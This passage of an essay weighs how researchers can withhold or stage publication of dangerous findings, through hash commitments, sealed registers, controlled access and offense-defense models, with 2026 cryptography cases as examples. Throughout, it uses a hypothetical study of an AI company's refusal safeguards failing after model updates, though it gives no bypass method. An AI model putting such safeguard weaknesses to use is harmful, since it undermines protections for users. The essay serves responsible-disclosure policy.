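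Al Ameen's rules for companies allow coarser statements and later publication, but forbid false or misleading statements of material fact. A company may remove a record only if it can explain why readers won't treat the absence as a clue. Al Ameen also tested decoys, which are extra records meant to confuse a reader, on invented people. The decoys halved the number of correct answers from the program they targeted, but didn't have this effect on a second program. In a research paper, a decoy might be a dozen irrelevant references, which would waste the time of anyone using the list honestly.

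A funder can delay or group its registry entries. For example, it might publish one entry a year for "twelve projects on AI safeguards, £4 million in total", which hides each project's cost, team and start date. But if the other eleven teams announce grants worth £3.55 million on their own websites, anyone can work out that the twelfth received £450,000. Similarly, delaying an entry doesn't hide a project if the university advertises a job on it in the meantime.

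Withholding authors' names helps only in a field large enough to hide them. It works better if a research group does it for a whole class of papers, because readers can tell that a single anonymous paper among twenty signed ones is the sensitive one.

### How a hash commitment works

Researchers who keep a result private may still want to prove later that they had it. They can do this with a hash commitment, which means publishing a short fingerprint of the text now and the text itself later. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that always produces the same fingerprint from the same text, so anyone can check that the two match. Changing even a comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint.

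Suppose the refusals group publishes a hash of the sentence "Company 2's refusals fail after event 7 because of technique 3". A rival who guesses the form of the sentence can learn the secret without reversing the hash, by hashing all 1,000 possible versions and looking for a match. A laptop can do this in well under a second.

To prevent this, the group adds random characters to the sentence before hashing it. If it adds 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16³² possible combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all for one guessed sentence. The group stores the random characters with the text and later publishes both. If it loses the characters, it can't prove that the hash came from that sentence.

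A commitment shows that a text existed, but not that it was true. A dishonest group could also commit to all 1,000 sentences and later reveal only the correct one, so readers need to know how many commitments it made. The date is only as reliable as the place where the fingerprint appeared.

### Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed flaws

Anthropic uses hash commitments for security flaws that its AI models find in other people's software. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, over 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. The company published hash commitments to the details of the flaws and promised to release those details once the flaws were fixed.

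By 2 November, the public ledger that Anthropic (2026) maintains had 7,349 entries. The company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629. Each entry becomes more informative over time:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The fingerprint and the commitment date |
| After it tells them | Also the entry's status, severity ratings and discovery date |
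| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw and its identifier |

An early entry reveals almost nothing on its own, because the flaw could be in any of hundreds of projects. It could reveal more when combined with other records. For example, nine entries dated 31 October 2026 had high severity ratings from both Claude and an outside security firm. If one project had rushed out an unexplained update a few days later, a reader might have linked the update to one of those entries.

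The ledger keeps withdrawn commitments visible, which makes it harder to commit to many guesses and quietly drop the wrong ones. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the fingerprint. A sceptic would want a dated copy from someone else.

### Sealed registration

Nobody can check the text behind a hash commitment until its authors release it. A group that wants an earlier check could deposit the whole paper with a trusted body, such as a funder or a government institute. That body would record the date, the authors and their conflicts of interest, and could have an expert read the paper. It could also put two groups in touch if they were unknowingly studying the same weakness, and confirm to a future employer that the virologist had done the work.

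Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, describes a researcher who loses credit for a discovery because there is no way to register it without publishing everything. AI safety research seems to have no established register for this purpose, and one would be an obvious target, as the OpenReview leak showed. Partnership on AI also suggests a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise on difficult cases.

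A trusted body can leak information before it publishes anything. In November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects (GeekRadar, *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group*, 2026). It appeared during online speculation about AI and encryption, although no public evidence had confirmed a practical break (Otto, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, 2026).

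An Anthropic engineer then shared a link to the page for the group's first statement, which said only that the statement was not yet public. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how this set off more speculation. Elon Musk repeated a rumour about 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken it. The page contained no finding, but a group that handles serious findings had already made a place for one. The group could have avoided this by issuing a statement every month, even with nothing to report.

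### Access by application

A group can also let outsiders apply to read a paper. Partnership on AI recommends considering this because approved readers can assess the work, reproduce it and build on it. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the group has to check applicants, which takes time. Those it turns away may complain of gatekeeping.

A related approach is to choose the readers or users in advance. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. This gives major defenders a head start but leaves out the maintainers of many small projects.

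Controlled access also depends on every reader's discretion. If each of 50 readers has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning a secret in public, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. On 30 November 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote on X that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) adds that the result apparently came entirely from prompting Claude. Outsiders therefore learned that Anthropic had a result, that an expert took it seriously and, apparently, how Anthropic had produced it.

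### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a model for deciding whether a result is worth withholding. Publication helps attackers if they would not otherwise have got the knowledge and can use it. People of middling skill, the group that mattered in the H5N1 dispute, gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

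Publication protects people only if defenders do not already have the knowledge and are able to use it to produce a fix. Someone has to work on the problem, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's model covers only deliberate misuse, and they say that people deciding whether to publish should also consider benefits such as scientific progress.

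Under this model, disclosing software flaws is usually the better choice, because developers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same about AI. When OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 language model in 2019, critics borrowed arguments from software security. One researcher who had replicated GPT-2 pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

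Shevlane and Dafoe describe a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The paper identified no simple and complete remedy except replacing the master-key system, so defenders learned of the problem but could not fix it cheaply.

The refusals project shows that an AI weakness can resemble either case. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can repair the safeguard once and protect everyone. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't recall their copies. Software has also become a less reassuring example. Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported by November. That share should rise, since some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, but AI models are finding flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe are right that lessons from software do not carry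 over automatically to AI, but how quickly a fix can reach users seems to matter more than whether the flaw is in software or in an AI model.

AI also complicates the idea of a Goldilocks zone. Capable agents let less skilled attackers apply a published method, so publication may help more people. Agents also let more skilled attackers discover the method independently, so withholding it stops fewer attackers. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

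### Three cryptography results from 2026

Researchers made different decisions about three results in cryptography that involved AI, and the model explains most of the differences:

| Result | Who was at risk | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attack on HAWK (July) | Almost nobody, since HAWK was only a candidate standard | Full details and demonstration code |
| Google DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit RSA (November) | Users of outdated systems, who can switch to longer keys | Two technical papers |
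| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately (announced in December) | Users of cryptography that takes a long time to replace | The weaknesses' existence and a general remedy |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published its full attack on HAWK, which halved the scheme's effective key size. It first consulted outside academics, gave advance copies to government and industry partners, and coordinated with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so publication probably prevented people from adopting a weak standard.

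WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind shared its work on attacking RSA in two technical papers, which let other experts check the calculations. There is no sign that the company withheld its methods, but it was cautious in testing them. Its AI agents forged signatures only in a closed simulation, using a trial key from an earlier academic study. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so anyone at risk could already switch to a longer key.

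Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive in December, when they jointly disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines. They advised people to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that should also resist quantum computers. Users can follow this advice without knowing the method, which is what an attacker would most want.

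The statement narrows the search even though it names no algorithm. Post-quantum standards replace public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses probably affect at least one of these. The news that two companies had independently found weaknesses also suggests that a third could.

### Advice from RAND and the Partnership on AI

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain an AI company's methods and set out five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. They describe what each level would require but deliberately don't say which methods should get which level.

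The two lowest levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds separate networks, formal rules for classifying information, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The highest two could require isolated, shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, perhaps implemented with the government's help.

The central principle is compartmentalisation, meaning fewer people know the whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than protecting a finished model does, because methods exist in conversations and documents as well as files. They also consider conference presentations a major risk, so a group reviewing its public records should include the abstracts and slides of its talks.

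The RAND study dates from 2026 and has no legal force. Partnership on AI's advice is also voluntary, but it is older. It describes NeurIPS's 2020 requirement to discuss the wider effects of research as recent, and still labels its practical resources as works in progress. A separate white paper gives six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals.

Partnership on AI thinks the responsible choice is usually to publish as openly as possible. For risky work, it suggests releasing a result in stages, on a date announced in advance, or when another group is close to publishing something similar. It also describes a scenario in which partial publication fails because an organisation misjudges which parts of its research are safe to release, and a student uses the released parts to reconstruct the rest.

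### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the NSA, said that the new cryptographic discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two statements may be consistent, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Independent cryptographers can't settle the question without details of the discoveries.

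Accountability suffers for the same reason. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials can question the companies, but the public can't judge whether the officials are asking the right questions.

Vague records also lead to duplicated work, as Wiener's wartime example showed. If a second funder doesn't realise that "research on AI safeguards" covers refusals after model updates, it may pay another team £450,000 to study the same thing. A sealed register could reveal the overlap, but only if both funders used it.

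Researchers who can't publish lose credit, and a hash commitment helps them claim it only after they reveal the text. Organisations that review publications can also lose recruits. Partnership on AI describes a talented young researcher who chooses an employer with no review process because publishing freely is better for a career. Careful organisations may therefore have to compensate staff in other ways, for example by counting private papers towards promotion.

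A company may also use safety as an excuse to protect its reputation or trade secrets. The company in the refusals project obviously benefits if nobody learns that its safeguards failed, even after it has fixed them. Outsiders can't tell this motive from genuine caution, because the company stays silent in both cases. The authors can limit the problem by agreeing on a publication date at the start and requiring someone with no stake in the company to approve any extension.

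### The case for full publication

Supporters of full publication argue that secrets of this kind rarely last. Two companies found cryptographic weaknesses separately in 2026, and they said themselves that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If capable attackers will find a weakness anyway, withholding the details mainly hurts defenders. The students who replicated GPT-2 wanted to show that partial publication was futile for this reason. Secrecy can also attract attention, as it did when Google withheld its quantum circuits. By contrast, publishing the attack on HAWK led the scheme's designers to confirm the problem and withdraw it.

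Delay can be useful even if the secret eventually comes out. Partnership on AI accepts that restricted release won't prevent misuse permanently, but says it can allow time to prepare. A foreign intelligence agency may already have a method that ordinary criminals do not, and keeping it from the criminals for a month helps if users get a fix in that time.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a group may as well publish because someone else soon will. If ten groups have the same result and all reason this way, the first to finish writing will release it before there is a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that each group ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

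This reply justifies a delay only if someone can use the time. It is strong for the refusals project, where the company expects a fix in thirty days, and weak for a result like the HAWK attack, which put almost nobody at risk. The hardest case is a dangerous method with no known defence, such as a way to make a pathogen that vaccines can't stop. Publishing it would do little for most defenders, but secrecy and all its drawbacks might have to last indefinitely.

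A group with good reason to withhold a method usually doesn't need to withhold everything else about the paper. The refusals group can keep its paper's title and all four names public. It needs to withhold only the reference list and three words on the grant page, and it can restore both once the company has fixed the safeguard.
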